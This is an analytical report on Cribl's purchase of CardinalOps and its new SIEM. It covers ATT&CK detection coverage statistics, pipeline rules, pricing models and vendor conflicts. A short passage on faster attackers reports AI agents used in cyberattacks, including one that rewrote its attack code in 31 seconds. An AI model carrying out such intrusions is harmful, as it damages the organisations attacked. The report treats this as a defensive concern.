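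Palo Alto Networks, another SIEM maker, criticized add-on products more directly in September. Its *Building an Agentic SOC* (2026) calls AI products that sit on top of existing security tools a "Band-Aid". These products investigate other tools' alerts, so they inherit those tools' blind spots. They also have to query several systems for each investigation, which takes time and computing power. The company did not name Cribl, and its objection about blind spots applies less to CardinalOps, which finds and repairs weak rules.

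The objection about repeated queries applies better to Sharp's picture of agents searching many stores, which also makes permissions harder to manage. An agent that handles the "mlopez" alert may need to read logs in two systems and disable an account in a third. Someone must decide what the agent may do in each system and keep those decisions consistent as staff and systems change. In a single platform, the customer could set most of these permissions in one place.

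Palo Alto Networks also pointed out that software that learns each user's normal behavior and software that automates responses to attacks both began as specialized products before larger security platforms gradually absorbed them. If detection engineering goes the same way, independent layers will not last long. Cribl's purchase of CardinalOps fits this pattern, since it made a specialized product part of a larger platform. The history is therefore stronger evidence against CardinalOps's prospects as an independent company than against Cribl's.

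In Splunk's 2025 security survey, 59% of respondents said that a unified platform leads to faster incident response, and 53% said that it reduces tool maintenance. Splunk sells such a platform, and the survey collected opinions rather than measuring response times.

The established vendors also disagree about what customers should do next. Palo Alto Networks, which gains when a customer leaves an older SIEM, wants companies to replace their old collection of tools with a unified platform. Splunk has the largest share of the market, according to Venture in Security, and gains when customers keep the SIEM they have. It has published a post called "7 Reasons to Question the Agentic SOC Rip-and-Replace Pitch".

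Splunk has adopted part of Cribl's argument. *Splunk rebuilds its platform around agents* (Gillin, 2026) reports that in September Splunk presented Cisco Data Fabric, a new design that can search data in outside storage without first copying it into Splunk. Mangesh Pimpalkhare, the executive in charge of the Splunk platform, said that duplicating and processing data drove up costs. If the design works well, Splunk customers could keep more logs in cheap storage and still search them with Splunk. Marty had warned in March that many of the SIEM's new rivals would quickly lose their edge if established vendors closed such gaps.

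### Cribl's two descriptions of CardinalOps

Cribl's statements in July support both readings. In his 14 July post, Sharp wrote that with CardinalOps added to its platform, Cribl now had "a full end-to-end security solution". A few paragraphs later, he wrote that CardinalOps "isn't 'the SIEM'" and called it one of the key capabilities needed to build something better.

Mumcuoglu's statements differ in the same way. In the release he promised an open alternative to the SIEM. In another statement, printed by SiliconANGLE the same day, he said joining Cribl would help customers improve detections across the SIEM and the other tools they already had.

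TechTarget reported that the first integration was carefully described as "SIEM-like", both by Sharp and in the release. That phrase does not appear in the release on Cribl's website, where Cribl promises "everything a SIEM does, on telemetry infrastructure customers already own". The phrase may come from the interview with Sharp or from an earlier version of the release.

The statements are easiest to reconcile if CardinalOps by itself is a layer on top of the SIEM, but also one part of a platform that Cribl was still building into a replacement. Sharp's post supports this reading, since he also wrote that there was a lot of work ahead and that the job would take more than one acquisition. Gates told customers they could keep the tools they trusted and modernize on their own timeline.

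The phrase "full end-to-end security solution" is accurate only if the work ends with a working detection rule. A security team's work continues until someone has dealt with the intruder, and Sosnowski's list shows how much of that work Cribl did not yet cover. Sharp's "now" was also premature, since SiliconANGLE noted on the day of the announcement that the integration was still a plan and that nothing had changed yet.

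Marty had described this kind of gradual path four months before the deal, calling data pipelines a "Trojan horse". A customer buys a pipeline to save money, and its data then reaches the SIEM through the pipeline vendor's software. The vendor adds search, then lightweight detections, then simple rules, until its product resembles a simple SIEM. By then the customer can change SIEMs more easily, because all its log sources connect to the pipeline.

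CardinalOps could make the last step easier still. Hundreds of existing rules make it harder for a company to leave its SIEM, because someone has to rewrite each one for the new system. CardinalOps already analyzes those rules, so it might also help translate them for Cribl's platform. Cribl did not announce such a feature in July, but it would be a natural use of the acquisition.

There is also a good argument that a layer keeps the SIEM in place. Venture in Security argues that Cribl and similar tools extended Splunk's dominance, although many people had expected them to kill it. Customers could send some of their data to cheaper storage, which made it easier to keep paying for Splunk. CardinalOps could have the same effect, because a company has less reason to replace a SIEM that has fewer broken rules and raises fewer false alarms.

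### Where the readings part

If Cribl is a layer on top of the SIEM, a customer whose SIEM contract is about to expire should renew it and perhaps buy less capacity. If Cribl can soon replace the SIEM, a short renewal makes more sense, because it gives the customer time to move its detection rules to Cribl.

CardinalOps can raise detection coverage in the SIEM a customer already has, so if higher coverage improves protection as much as Cribl claims, the customer can get much of the benefit without replacing anything. If covering more techniques does little to catch intruders, Cribl's case for replacement rests mainly on price and on Sharp's prediction about agents.

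Cribl would also have to supply the parts that Abraham and Sosnowski found missing, or show that customers' own agents can do the work. The Datatech Times' *Cribl enters SIEM market and launches AI gateway StreamAI* (2026) reports that Cribl presented its own SIEM at its September conference, so it did not leave the work entirely to customers. The analysts' doubts now apply to how complete and reliable that product is.

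A customer that adds Cribl and CardinalOps on top of its SIEM pays for all three, and saves money only if the SIEM bill falls by more than the other two cost. A customer that replaces its SIEM eventually stops paying for it, but has to run both systems during the move and retrain its analysts.

Cribl will find it harder to stay neutral as it adds the parts of a SIEM it lacks. In April 2025, Cribl (2025) announced a partnership with Palo Alto Networks to help customers move from older SIEMs to Palo Alto's Cortex XSIAM. Cribl could recommend XSIAM freely while it had no SIEM to sell. Once it has one, it will be advising customers on where to send their security logs while competing with Palo Alto Networks, Splunk and Microsoft. CardinalOps faces a similar conflict, because it needs continued access to rival SIEMs to repair their rules, and Cribl has to decide how much to spend on improving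 products it hopes to replace.

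## Whether higher detection coverage means better protection

Cribl's argument for CardinalOps relies on CardinalOps research that Cribl cited in its post of 15 July 2026. In that research, companies collected enough data to cover about 90% of ATT&CK techniques but had rules for only about 21%. About 13% of their rules were broken and could fail without anyone noticing. If companies can close the gap between data and rules, and catch more intruders by doing so, they can improve their protection without paying for more data.

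### Where the figures come from

The figures come from the fifth edition of CardinalOps's annual report on SIEMs, released in June 2025. According to BetaNews, the report drew on more than 13,000 unique detection rules from hundreds of SIEMs in everyday use. CardinalOps does not seem to have published a 2026 edition, so Cribl was citing year-old results.

In the 2022 edition, CardinalOps said it based its figures on anonymized configuration data from live SIEMs made by Splunk, Microsoft, IBM and Sumo Logic. This is an advantage over a survey, because a security manager may not know that a rule has stopped working.

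The table below shows all five editions. The 2021 results come from Security Magazine, and the 2025 results from Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*. Most of the other results come from the company's own publications, including CardinalOps (2023) and CardinalOps (2024). A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

| Edition | Rules analyzed | Techniques with a rule | Techniques the data could support | Broken rules |
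|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 16% | – | 25% |
| 2022 | "thousands" | 20% | – | 15% |
| 2023 | more than 4,000 | 24% | 94% | 12% |
| 2024 | more than 3,000 | 19% | 87% | 18% |
| 2025 | more than 13,000 | 21% | over 90% | 13% |

Coverage rose for two years, dropped by five percentage points in 2024 and then partly recovered. The growth of the ATT&CK catalogue explains little of the drop. According to eSecurity Planet's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 76 Percent of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, the average SIEM had rules for 24% of 196 techniques in 2023, or about 47. In 2024 it had rules for 38 of 201, or 19%. If it had still covered 47, the 2024 figure would have been 23%.

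A change in the sample is a more likely explanation. The 2025 sample had more than four times as many rules as the previous one, so the two-point rise that year may reflect a different group of companies rather than better rules.

In 2021, CardinalOps drew its sample from "select" customers, 90% of them multibillion-dollar multinationals. In 2022 it again described large multinationals but did not say whether they were customers. CardinalOps can only analyze a SIEM if the owner gives it access, so the later samples probably also consist of customers and companies trying the product. These companies may have worse rules than most, because a company with a known problem is more likely to look for help. They may also have better rules, because they can afford a detection team and some had already used CardinalOps to fix their rules. We can learn little about small companies from these figures.

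CardinalOps also had a product to sell, and about half of the 2022 edition's 27 pages described its software and customers. Figures showing low coverage and high data availability both make that software look more useful. The data availability figure also depends on the company's unpublished list of required logs.

Finally, the figures are averages. Four companies with coverage of 60%, 8%, 8% and 8% would also average 21%, and the first would need quite different help from the rest.

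### The figures applied to 200 techniques

Suppose ATT&CK had 200 techniques, which is close to the real number. A company that matched the 2025 averages would collect data for 180 of them and have rules for 42. If all 42 are among the 180, the company could write rules for another 138 techniques using data it already collects, and would need new logs only for the remaining 20.

The 13% is a share of rules, and one technique may have several rules, so the number of techniques with a working rule is not necessarily 13% below 42, or about 37. For example, the company might have 300 rules, 39 of them broken. If every broken rule shares its technique with a working rule, all 42 techniques still have a working rule. But if 39 techniques have a single rule each, all of them broken, and the other 261 rules belong to the remaining three techniques, only those three have working rules.

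Real rule sets are less extreme. Virkud, Inam and colleagues counted the rules for each technique in three commercial products (*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, USENIX Security 2024). Their counts imply that roughly a fifth to a quarter of covered techniques had only one rule. If the imagined company followed the same pattern, about ten of its 42 techniques would have only one rule each. Random faults in 13% of all rules would then leave only one or two techniques without a working rule.

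However, faults often occur together. A single renamed field can break every rule for a technique, so the loss could be larger than one or two. It is also unclear whether CardinalOps already excluded techniques whose only rules were broken when it calculated the 21%.

### How much of a technique a rule catches

Windows lets users schedule a program to start at a set time. Intruders use this feature to restart their software after a reboot, so ATT&CK lists it as a technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) describes several ways to create a scheduled task. An intruder can run the command-line tool schtasks.exe, use the scripting language PowerShell, supply a task definition in a file, or edit the Windows Registry directly. A rule that looks only for schtasks.exe can miss the other methods, but a coverage map will still show the technique in green.

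Feffer leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which has proposed a finer measure. Its researchers list the distinct ways to carry out a technique and count how many a team's rules can detect. If there are eight known ways and the rules detect two, the team's coverage of that technique is 2/8.

The center also scores the quality of each rule. A rule is robust if intruders can't easily avoid it, and precise if it rarely fires on harmless activity. These aims often conflict. A rule that looks for a malicious program by file name is precise, but an intruder can rename the file. A rule that fires on every new scheduled task is hard to avoid, but administrators will set it off all the time.

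In September 2026 the center released a calculator that applies these measures to rules written in Sigma, an open format for detection rules. Its detailed data on log fields covers Windows security events and Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, so the calculator is less useful for rules that use cloud or email logs.

The number of ways that rules catch can matter as much as the number of techniques they cover. Suppose an intruder uses ten techniques in the course of an attack, and each has the same independent chance of triggering a rule. That chance is the share of techniques with a rule, multiplied by the share of ways those rules catch. The probability of at least one alert is then 1 − (1 − chance)^10:

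| Techniques with a rule | Ways the rules catch | Chance of at least one alert |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | all | 91% |
| 21% | one in four | 42% |
| 21% | one in two | 67% |
| 42% | one in four | 67% |

The first row shows why low coverage can sound worse than it is. In 2023 CardinalOps wrote that attackers could use around 150 techniques that the SIEM would not detect. But an intruder usually needs many techniques, and the company only has to notice one of them in time. The second row shows how quickly this advantage shrinks if the rules are shallow. In the last two rows, doubling the depth of a team's existing rules helps as much as doubling the number of techniques it covers.

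In real attacks, skilled intruders know which rules are common and choose techniques to avoid them, so the chance of detection may be much lower. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it.

### Important techniques and false alarms

Coverage gives every technique the same weight, but attackers use some far more often than others. Help Net Security reports that companies in the 2025 sample had rules for four of the ten techniques most common in real attacks. That is 40%, almost twice their coverage of the whole catalogue, which suggests that security teams write rules for common techniques first. The six without rules are more urgent than most of the other gaps.

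A rule's value also depends on when in an attack it fires. One of the common techniques CardinalOps listed in 2022 was encrypting a victim's data, the last step in many ransomware attacks. A rule that detects the encryption fires after the damage has started, while one that catches the intruder's scheduled task days earlier gives the company a chance to prevent it. Both rules add the same amount to the coverage score.

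New rules also create work. If the imagined company wrote one rule for each of its 138 gaps and each rule raised two false alarms a day, analysts would have 276 extra alerts to check daily. At ten minutes each, that is 46 hours of work, or almost six people working full shifts. Analysts could easily miss an important alert among so many false ones.

Analysts' workload would depend on a few noisy rules. In CardinalOps's 2021 sample, 15% of the rules produced 95% of the cases analysts handled. The company took this as a sign of false alarms, although a rule that catches a common attack will also produce many cases. A team could probably add dozens of quiet rules without much trouble if it tested each one first.

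Some techniques may be impossible to detect without many false alarms. In *Context to Confidence*, Cunningham and Feffer (2026) call a technique ambiguous if analysts can't tell from the records it leaves whether the person using it meant harm. For example, the record of a new scheduled task often looks the same whether an administrator or an intruder created it, so analysts need other evidence, such as what the same account did just before. A company may therefore have data for a technique that counts toward CardinalOps's 90% but be unable to write a useful rule for it.

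### Coverage in commercial products

Virkud and colleagues tested whether coverage works as a measure of security. In October 2022 they collected the detection rules that three vendors supplied with their products: 867 from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic. They compared the ATT&CK labels on these rules with the 191 techniques then in the catalogue.

The three rule sets covered between 48% and 55% of the techniques. Splunk and Elastic give each rule a risk score, which helps analysts decide what to look at first. When the researchers kept only the high-risk rules, coverage fell to about 25%. So about half of the covered techniques had only lower-risk rules, which an overworked team might ignore.

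Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products. The researchers looked for reasons in the ATT&CK descriptions. The only known ways to detect 21 of the techniques were ineffective, often because they would cause too many false alarms. Another eight take place on systems the victim doesn't control, such as when an attacker studies a company's employees on social media. A score of 100% is therefore a poor goal, because a company would have to add bad rules to pursue it.

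The researchers also found that vendors label similar rules differently. They identified 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacker groups, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of these, no two products agreed on a single technique. Only one threat had identical labels across all the products that named it. Part of the disagreement is legitimate, because one hacker group may use many techniques and each vendor may have written rules for different ones.

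But the labels also differed when the rules were almost the same. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule for detecting unusual use of nslookup, a standard program for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labeled such use as a way for attackers to communicate with a hacked computer, while Splunk labeled it as a way to steal data. A customer that switched from one product to the other would see one gap close and another open on its map, although its protection had hardly changed.

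A company can raise its score without writing a rule. If a team adds a second label to an old rule, the map may show one more technique as covered even though the rule detects nothing new. About 15% of the rules in the study had more than one label, and one Splunk rule had six.

MITRE advises against treating its catalogue as a checklist and warns users in its guidelines not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique. One MITRE employee told the researchers that inconsistent labels may not be a problem, since the details of each detection matter more than the coverage score. But a company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that some of its customers believed 90% coverage meant they were "90% secure".

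This study examined vendors' rules, not the rules customers run, and staged no attacks, so it can't show how many intruders a company with 50% coverage would catch. The study does help interpret CardinalOps's 21%, which measures coverage in the SIEM alone and can make a company look less protected than it is. A company with that SIEM coverage could also have Carbon Black on its laptops and servers. If it used all of Carbon Black's standard rules, it would have rules for at least 55% of the techniques in the 2022 catalogue.

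### The value of knowing a gap

CardinalOps, whose product measures coverage, has a more favorable view of it. An article in Cyber Defense Magazine, apparently written by the company, called coverage "an ideal metric to track and report". CardinalOps made a more modest case in its 2022 report. It quoted a review of a book by Douglas Hubbard, a writer on measurement, to argue that a figure doesn't have to be exact if it reduces uncertainty. It also advised security teams to ask both whether they detect a technique and whether they "detect it well".

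The more modest claim, that coverage maps help companies find gaps, is convincing. If a map shows that a company has no rule for password guessing, that is useful to know even if the rest of the map is unreliable. The security team may find that its EDR software already covers the technique or that a rule exists under another label, or it may decide that the risk is small. In each case, it has made a decision about a gap that it might otherwise have discovered during an attack.

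Practitioners who don't sell such software also see value in this. The specialist who wrote for SANS in 2026 described a search that was "completely futile", even though data was arriving and the tool was running. The specialist also criticized teams that map their rules to ATT&CK without systematically defining "covered". A team that defines the term carefully can still use the map.

An empty square on the map is generally better evidence of what the SIEM will detect than a green one. If the SIEM has no rule for a technique, it will probably miss it, unless a rule with another label catches it. But a single rule may catch most attempts or almost none. CardinalOps is therefore more useful for finding things to check than for proving to a board that the company is safe.

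The figure for broken rules has the clearest connection to protection. A rule that was written for a good reason but can never fire is a fault, even though people can disagree about which techniques deserve a rule. Repairing it restores protection the company thought it had. Some broken rules cover threats that no longer matter, so a team should still repair the important ones first.

### Tests of the AI and of the product

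Independent evidence on how well AI assigns rules to techniques is limited. *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* describes the task as difficult because a model has about 670 techniques and sub-techniques to choose from, compared with only 14 broad attacker goals. The paper dates from February 2025, so its results would be weak evidence of how well the language models available in late 2026 perform. It also tested a different system from CardinalOps's.

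Any test of this kind also needs correct answers to compare with the model's labels, but Virkud and colleagues showed that experts at different vendors often disagree. A model that copied Splunk's labels perfectly would be marked wrong on the nslookup rule in a test based on Elastic's labels. A high score may therefore mean that a model has learned one vendor's habits. A fairer test would accept several reasonable labels for each rule and count only clear mistakes.

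MITRE's center has used a language model to turn ATT&CK descriptions and a public collection of attack tests into a list of the distinct ways to carry out each technique. Feffer does not report how often the model made mistakes. But the work suggests that AI could help CardinalOps measure depth as well as coverage, which would answer one of the main criticisms of its scores.

Rules written by AI need a different test. Researchers would have to run each rule on recordings of real attacks to count how many it catches, and on weeks of ordinary activity to count its false alarms. CardinalOps has not published such results for its own rules.

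No independent trial appears to have measured whether customers catch more attacks with CardinalOps, either. The company's published customer results count rules added or repaired and techniques covered. These figures show that the software gets work done, but a team could add 475 rules and still miss the next attack.

Such a trial would be possible. MITRE has staged attacks on security products every year since 2018, as *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) describes. Its staff recreate a real hacker group's typical attack in a controlled environment and record which steps each EDR product detects. Researchers could run the same kind of test on a company's SIEM before and after CardinalOps repaired its rules, counting the steps detected and the false alarms, and measuring the time until an analyst responded. For a fair comparison, they should also give a second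 team the same number of hours to improve the rules by hand.

### Faster attackers

A common argument for automating this work is that attackers are getting faster. Cribl has cited CrowdStrike's figure that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, and AI can shorten some steps much further. In an attack called JadePuffer, an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But the attack was clumsy. The ransom note may have contained an invented bitcoin address, which would have left the victim unable to pay.

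By November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Martin gives no figure for the rise. The attackers used AI frameworks originally built for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organization to find its weaknesses. These frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people working without them, and they cost little to run. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks were new.

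The NCSC's account partly supports the case for CardinalOps. The attacks it described were noisy and easy to detect, so ordinary rules that work should catch many of them. A broken rule is more dangerous when an automated attacker may try every login page a company has. Familiar attacks also suit a product based on ATT&CK, which only includes methods that attackers have already used. The NCSC warned, however, that future attack frameworks may be quieter. Rules that are hard to avoid would matter more against those than a high coverage score.

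Attackers' speed also creates problems that coverage doesn't measure. The password rule described earlier runs every five minutes, so an agent that needs 31 seconds to revise its code could make nine attempts between runs. Even if the rule then raises an alert, the intruder may have moved on before an analyst opens it. A company worried about fast attackers has to run its most important rules more often and respond to alerts more quickly, perhaps by letting software disable an account without waiting for a person.

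Defenders can't automate such responses as freely as attackers can automate attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, made this point in September. An attacker can usually try again if an agent makes a mistake, but a defender's agent that wrongly disables accounts can stop a hospital or a bank from working. Finding and repairing detection rules is a safer use of AI, as long as someone checks the changes.

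The NCSC mainly advised prevention, saying that good security practice could stop nearly everything it had seen. On 1 December it called for faster action after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours. A company with dozens of outdated servers open to the internet would probably gain more from fixing them than from raising its detection coverage from 21% to 30%.

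## Whether Cribl can replace a SIEM, cost less and stay neutral

In the eleven weeks after it announced the CardinalOps deal, Cribl added detection features to its platform, bought a second set of security technology and introduced its own SIEM, Cribl Detect. Buyers can now compare that product with the SIEM they already run. Cribl also now competes directly with companies whose SIEMs it had helped supply with data.

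### Detections inside the pipeline

On 3 August 2026, Cribl announced that detection rules would run inside Cribl Stream, its pipeline. It wrote that it "is bringing" the rules to Stream, so customers may have had to wait for them. Cribl also presented the first features built on CardinalOps, which find gaps and broken rules, and an app that tracks how a company's staff and software use AI models. The app shows what the models cost and whether anyone has put sensitive data into a prompt.

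A rule in the pipeline can catch a threat that a single record gives away. Suppose researchers have linked the internet address 203.0.113.50 to a ransomware gang. The pipeline keeps a list of such addresses in memory and compares each firewall record with it:

```
for each firewall record:
    if "destination" is on the list of known bad addresses:
        raise an alert
        send the record to the SIEM
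    otherwise:
        send the record to cheaper storage
```

The check needs only the record and the list, so it can raise an alert within seconds, while the password rule described earlier may not run again for five minutes. Cribl also recommends pipeline rules for canary events. A canary is bait, such as an account that no employee uses, so even a single login to it is suspicious.

Suppose an intruder guesses passwords slowly, trying one on the account "mlopez" every half hour. No ten-minute period contains more than one failed login, so the password rule, with its threshold of 20, never fires. Over a week the attempts add up to 336. To detect them, the software has to keep a record of the earlier failures as each new one arrives.

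A pipeline could keep a running count of failures for every account, and even 50,000 counters would take up little memory. But large pipelines usually divide records among many parallel processes, so one account's failures may be split between them, and a process that restarts may lose its count. A counter also tracks only what an engineer thought to count in advance. If researchers link 203.0.113.50 to the gang today, an analyst will want to know whether any laptop connected to it last month. The pipeline has already passed those records on, so the analyst has to search stored history. Backtesting, which means running a new rule on old data to see how often it would have fired, also requires stored history.

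Pipeline rules therefore supplement a SIEM. Their value also depends on the quality of the list, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes.

### Radiant Security's technology

On 19 August, Cribl bought technology from Radiant Security, which used AI to handle alerts after a detection rule had fired. Cribl (2026) said it had bought technology assets, including intellectual property, which suggests that it did not buy the whole company. It did not disclose the price or say whether any of Radiant's engineers would join.

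Many security teams automate their response to alerts with playbooks, fixed lists of steps for each type of alert. A playbook for failed logins might look up the account's owner, check where the attempts came from and send the owner a message. According to Cribl, Radiant's technology instead works out the steps for each alert as it arrives. If the attempts on "mlopez" came from inside the office, the software might first find out which laptop they came from. If they came from abroad, it might check whether the employee was traveling. The software runs these searches wherever the data is stored.

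This approach should help with alerts that nobody planned for, but it is harder to audit than a playbook because two similar alerts may get different treatment. Cribl published no error rate with the announcement, though software that dismisses a real attack as harmless may leave the intruder undisturbed for weeks.

In August, Cribl was still adapting the technology to its platform and described the benefits in the future tense. Its current company profile lists an AI SOC among the products that run on the platform, but it is unclear when customers could first use that product.

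### Cribl Detect

Cribl introduced Detect on 29 September at CriblCon, its conference in Chicago, with a release called "Introducing Cribl Detect, Delivering a New Way to SIEM". On the conference website, Cribl (2026) described it as a complete SIEM at "up to 50% less cost". According to Cribl's press page, Detect separates analysis from storage so that cost decisions "don't create blind spots" (Cribl).

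When a company with a traditional SIEM moves its address log to cheaper storage, its detection rules usually can no longer read the log. If Detect works as Cribl describes, the rules could still read it there, so the company wouldn't have to pay the full SIEM price to keep the log included in detection.

It is less clear whether every customer can buy Detect. Cribl has described it in the present tense since the launch, and its company profile refers to "its own SIEM", so the product is probably on sale. But Cribl listed no price or sale date on the conference website, and software companies often limit new products to selected customers at first. The Datatech Times reported the launch a day later, but its article adds little independent evidence because it used AI to draft the text from Cribl's announcement.

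CardinalOps's team seems to have had a leading role. Mumcuoglu, its co-founder, wrote "A new way to SIEM starts with a new foundation", one of the launch posts in Cribl's *Announcements*. Detect probably takes its coverage map, rule checks and many of its ready-made rules from CardinalOps. Its storage and search more likely come from Cribl Lake and Cribl Search, since CardinalOps sold neither kind of product. Eleven weeks is a short time to build a SIEM, even with AI writing much of the code, so Cribl had probably started before the deal.

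Owning the SIEM should also make CardinalOps's work easier. In Splunk or Microsoft's SIEM, CardinalOps's software can read and change only what the vendor's API allows. In Detect, Cribl controls the pipeline, the stored data and the rules, so if a supplier renames a field, Cribl could warn the customer before the change breaks a rule.

The next table compares Cribl's products with the functions analysts found missing in July. "Not found" means there is no clear public evidence of the function, although Detect may include it.

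| Function | Status by early December 2026 | What Cribl offers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Not found | Pipeline rules can use a list of bad addresses, but someone has to supply it |
| Threat hunting | Not found | Analysts can search stored data by hand, without a guided hunting workflow |
| Investigation by analysts | Released | A workspace in Cribl Search, with templates |
| Investigation by AI | Announced | Radiant's technology |
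| Case management | Not found | – |
| Response | Announced | Radiant's technology for resolving alerts |

Cribl had some investigation tools before the deal. It promotes Cribl Search as a workspace where analysts and AI can examine data from several tools together (Cribl). In May 2026 it added notebook templates, which let a team reuse the same steps in each investigation.

Some of the missing functions don't have to stop a company from switching. It can buy threat intelligence from an outside provider and load it into the pipeline, and many companies already track security cases in their IT department's ticketing software. Response is harder to replace because the software needs permission to disable accounts or disconnect laptops, and many customers won't grant Cribl that permission until it has a record of reliable operation.

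Cribl's November announcements were about its older business. On 10 November it bought Tero, saying the deal would help it lead in observability, which means monitoring whether systems work properly. A week later it announced that the research firm Gartner had named it a leader in observability pipelines, a category that does not include SIEMs.

### Promises about price

Sharp's aim of "double the data for the dollar" would halve the price per gigabyte, the largest saving Cribl now advertises for Detect. He explained his plan to TechTarget by quoting Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos: "Your margin is my opportunity." In other words, Sharp believes established vendors charge far more than their products cost to provide. If he is right, those vendors can also afford to cut their prices when customers threaten to leave.

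Cribl's figure of "up to 50%" is a maximum, and the company did not state which SIEM or data volume it used for comparison. CrowdStrike has claimed savings of up to 80% over three years for its own SIEM, according to Security Boulevard's *Security Gamechangers* (2025). The same article mentions an unnamed customer that saved $1 million a year by leaving an older system. Each vendor chose its own comparison, so the two percentages can't show which product is cheaper.

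Mumcuoglu promised in July that customers would pay for protection rather than data volume. Cribl does not appear to have published a price that works this way. Separating analysis from storage would let it charge for the searches customers run, but this would not be a price for protection either. The password rule runs every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A team that paid for each run might schedule the rule once an hour to save money, which would give intruders more time before anyone noticed them.

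Few of Cribl's prices are public. According to its website, Cribl lets companies process up to 1 terabyte a day without a license. Sacra's *Cribl targets telemetry for IT teams* reports that Cribl Lake storage is free up to 1 terabyte a day and priced by data volume above that. Cribl's offer mentions processing but not storage, so Sacra may have confused the two.

### An invented company with 1 terabyte a day

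In this hypothetical example, a company produces 1,000 gigabytes of logs a day and sends all of them to a SIEM that charges $4 per gigabyte. The company pays $4,000 a day, or about $1.46 million a year.

It then installs a pipeline that costs $0.40 for every gigabyte passing through it. The pipeline sends 400 gigabytes a day to the SIEM and 600 to storage that costs $0.20 per gigabyte, including searches. The new daily cost is:

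```
SIEM:       400 GB  x $4.00  =  $1,600
pipeline: 1,000 GB  x $0.40  =    $400
storage:    600 GB  x $0.20  =    $120
total                           $2,120
```

The company's SIEM bill falls by 60%, but its overall saving is 47% because it also pays for the pipeline and storage. Sacra says Cribl cuts customers' bills for other platforms by 30% to 90%, but this kind of figure leaves out what customers pay Cribl.

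The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Daily cost before | Daily cost after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $2,120 | 47% less |
| Only 30% of the data can leave the SIEM | $4,000 | $3,260 | 19% less |
| Frequent searches raise the storage cost to $1.50 per gigabyte | $4,000 | $2,900 | 28% less |
| The SIEM charges only $1 per gigabyte | $1,000 | $920 | 8% less |
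| The SIEM bill stays the same until the contract ends | $4,000 | $4,520 | 13% more |

The price of the old SIEM matters most. At $4 per gigabyte, the company breaks even if it moves about 11% of its data, but at $1 it has to move half. Cribl's offer is therefore most attractive to customers with expensive SIEMs, and it will become less attractive if Splunk and its competitors lower their prices.

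The cost of searches depends on how often analysts need the stored logs. According to a service description on the British government's procurement site, Digital Marketplace (2026), customers can search data in Cribl Lake without moving or "rehydrating" it (restoring archived data to a system that can search it). This removes one expense, but the computing power for searches still costs money.

If the company qualified for Cribl's free processing, its pipeline would cost nothing and the total saving would rise to 57%, but it might not stay free for long. Cribl has based its pitch on telemetry growing by about 30% a year while budgets stay flat or shrink, according to Futurum Group's *Make It So*. At that rate, the company would pass 1 terabyte almost immediately, and its $2,120 daily bill would grow back past $4,000 within three years if prices stayed the same. A lower price per gigabyte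 gives customers a few years of relief, but their bills will keep growing as long as they pay by volume.

Replacing the SIEM with Detect might not save much more than keeping it and adding a pipeline. If Detect delivered the full 50% saving, with storage and the pipeline included, the company would pay $2,000 a day, only $120 less than with the SIEM it already knows. If the saving were 30%, it would pay $2,800, more than if it kept the old SIEM and added a pipeline. Running both systems during a six-month move would cost an extra $2,000 a day, even at the full discount, and the company would need another six months to earn that back.

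A discount on the whole SIEM may also save less than switching to a vendor that doesn't charge for some data. Security Boulevard reports that CrowdStrike does not charge its SIEM customers for data from its own Falcon security software. If 400 of the company's 1,000 gigabytes came from Falcon and CrowdStrike charged $4 per gigabyte for the rest, the bill would fall to $2,400 without any data leaving the SIEM. The company would still have to pay for Falcon, but many companies already do.

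Customer results would be better evidence than these calculations, but there seem to be none yet for Detect that include costs before and after the change. OpsMatters' *SIEM Migration in 68 Days* (2025) describes how the University of Pittsburgh replaced its SIEM within 68 days of first installing a Cribl product. The university used Cribl to consolidate its log collection programs and reduce the data it sent on. The description says that the university avoided "ballooning" costs but gives no amounts. The university moved to Microsoft Sentinel, so its experience shows that Cribl can make it easier to change SIEMs but is little evidence about Cribl's own SIEM.

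### Selling alongside competitors

Pittsburgh's move gave Cribl a software sale and Microsoft a SIEM customer. If a similar university asked Cribl for help today, Cribl would have a reason to recommend Detect instead of Microsoft's SIEM.

Several other SIEM makers have relied on Cribl in the same way. CrowdStrike offers CrowdStream, a service powered by Cribl, for its Falcon Next-Gen SIEM, and its *Cribl Data Connector* lets customers use Cribl to bring in logs from other companies' products. Cribl had a booth at CrowdStrike's Fal.Con conference from 31 August to 2 September 2026, where it offered to help visitors build an "AI-ready SOC" around CrowdStrike's SIEM (Cribl, 2026). Cribl introduced Detect four weeks later.

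Besides the migration partnership of April 2025, Palo Alto Networks built an integration that lets Cribl send other vendors' data to Cortex XSIAM. Palo Alto Networks' *Flexible Security Data Management with Cortex XSIAM & Cribl* presents this as a way to improve detection by giving XSIAM more precise data. Exabeam, another SIEM maker, announced a partnership with Cribl in September 2025, according to Business Wire. Cribl would route useful logs to Exabeam's platform and less valuable ones to cheaper storage. Exabeam promised that every log it took in would support a business need and ATT&CK coverage, which is close to what Cribl now promises with CardinalOps.

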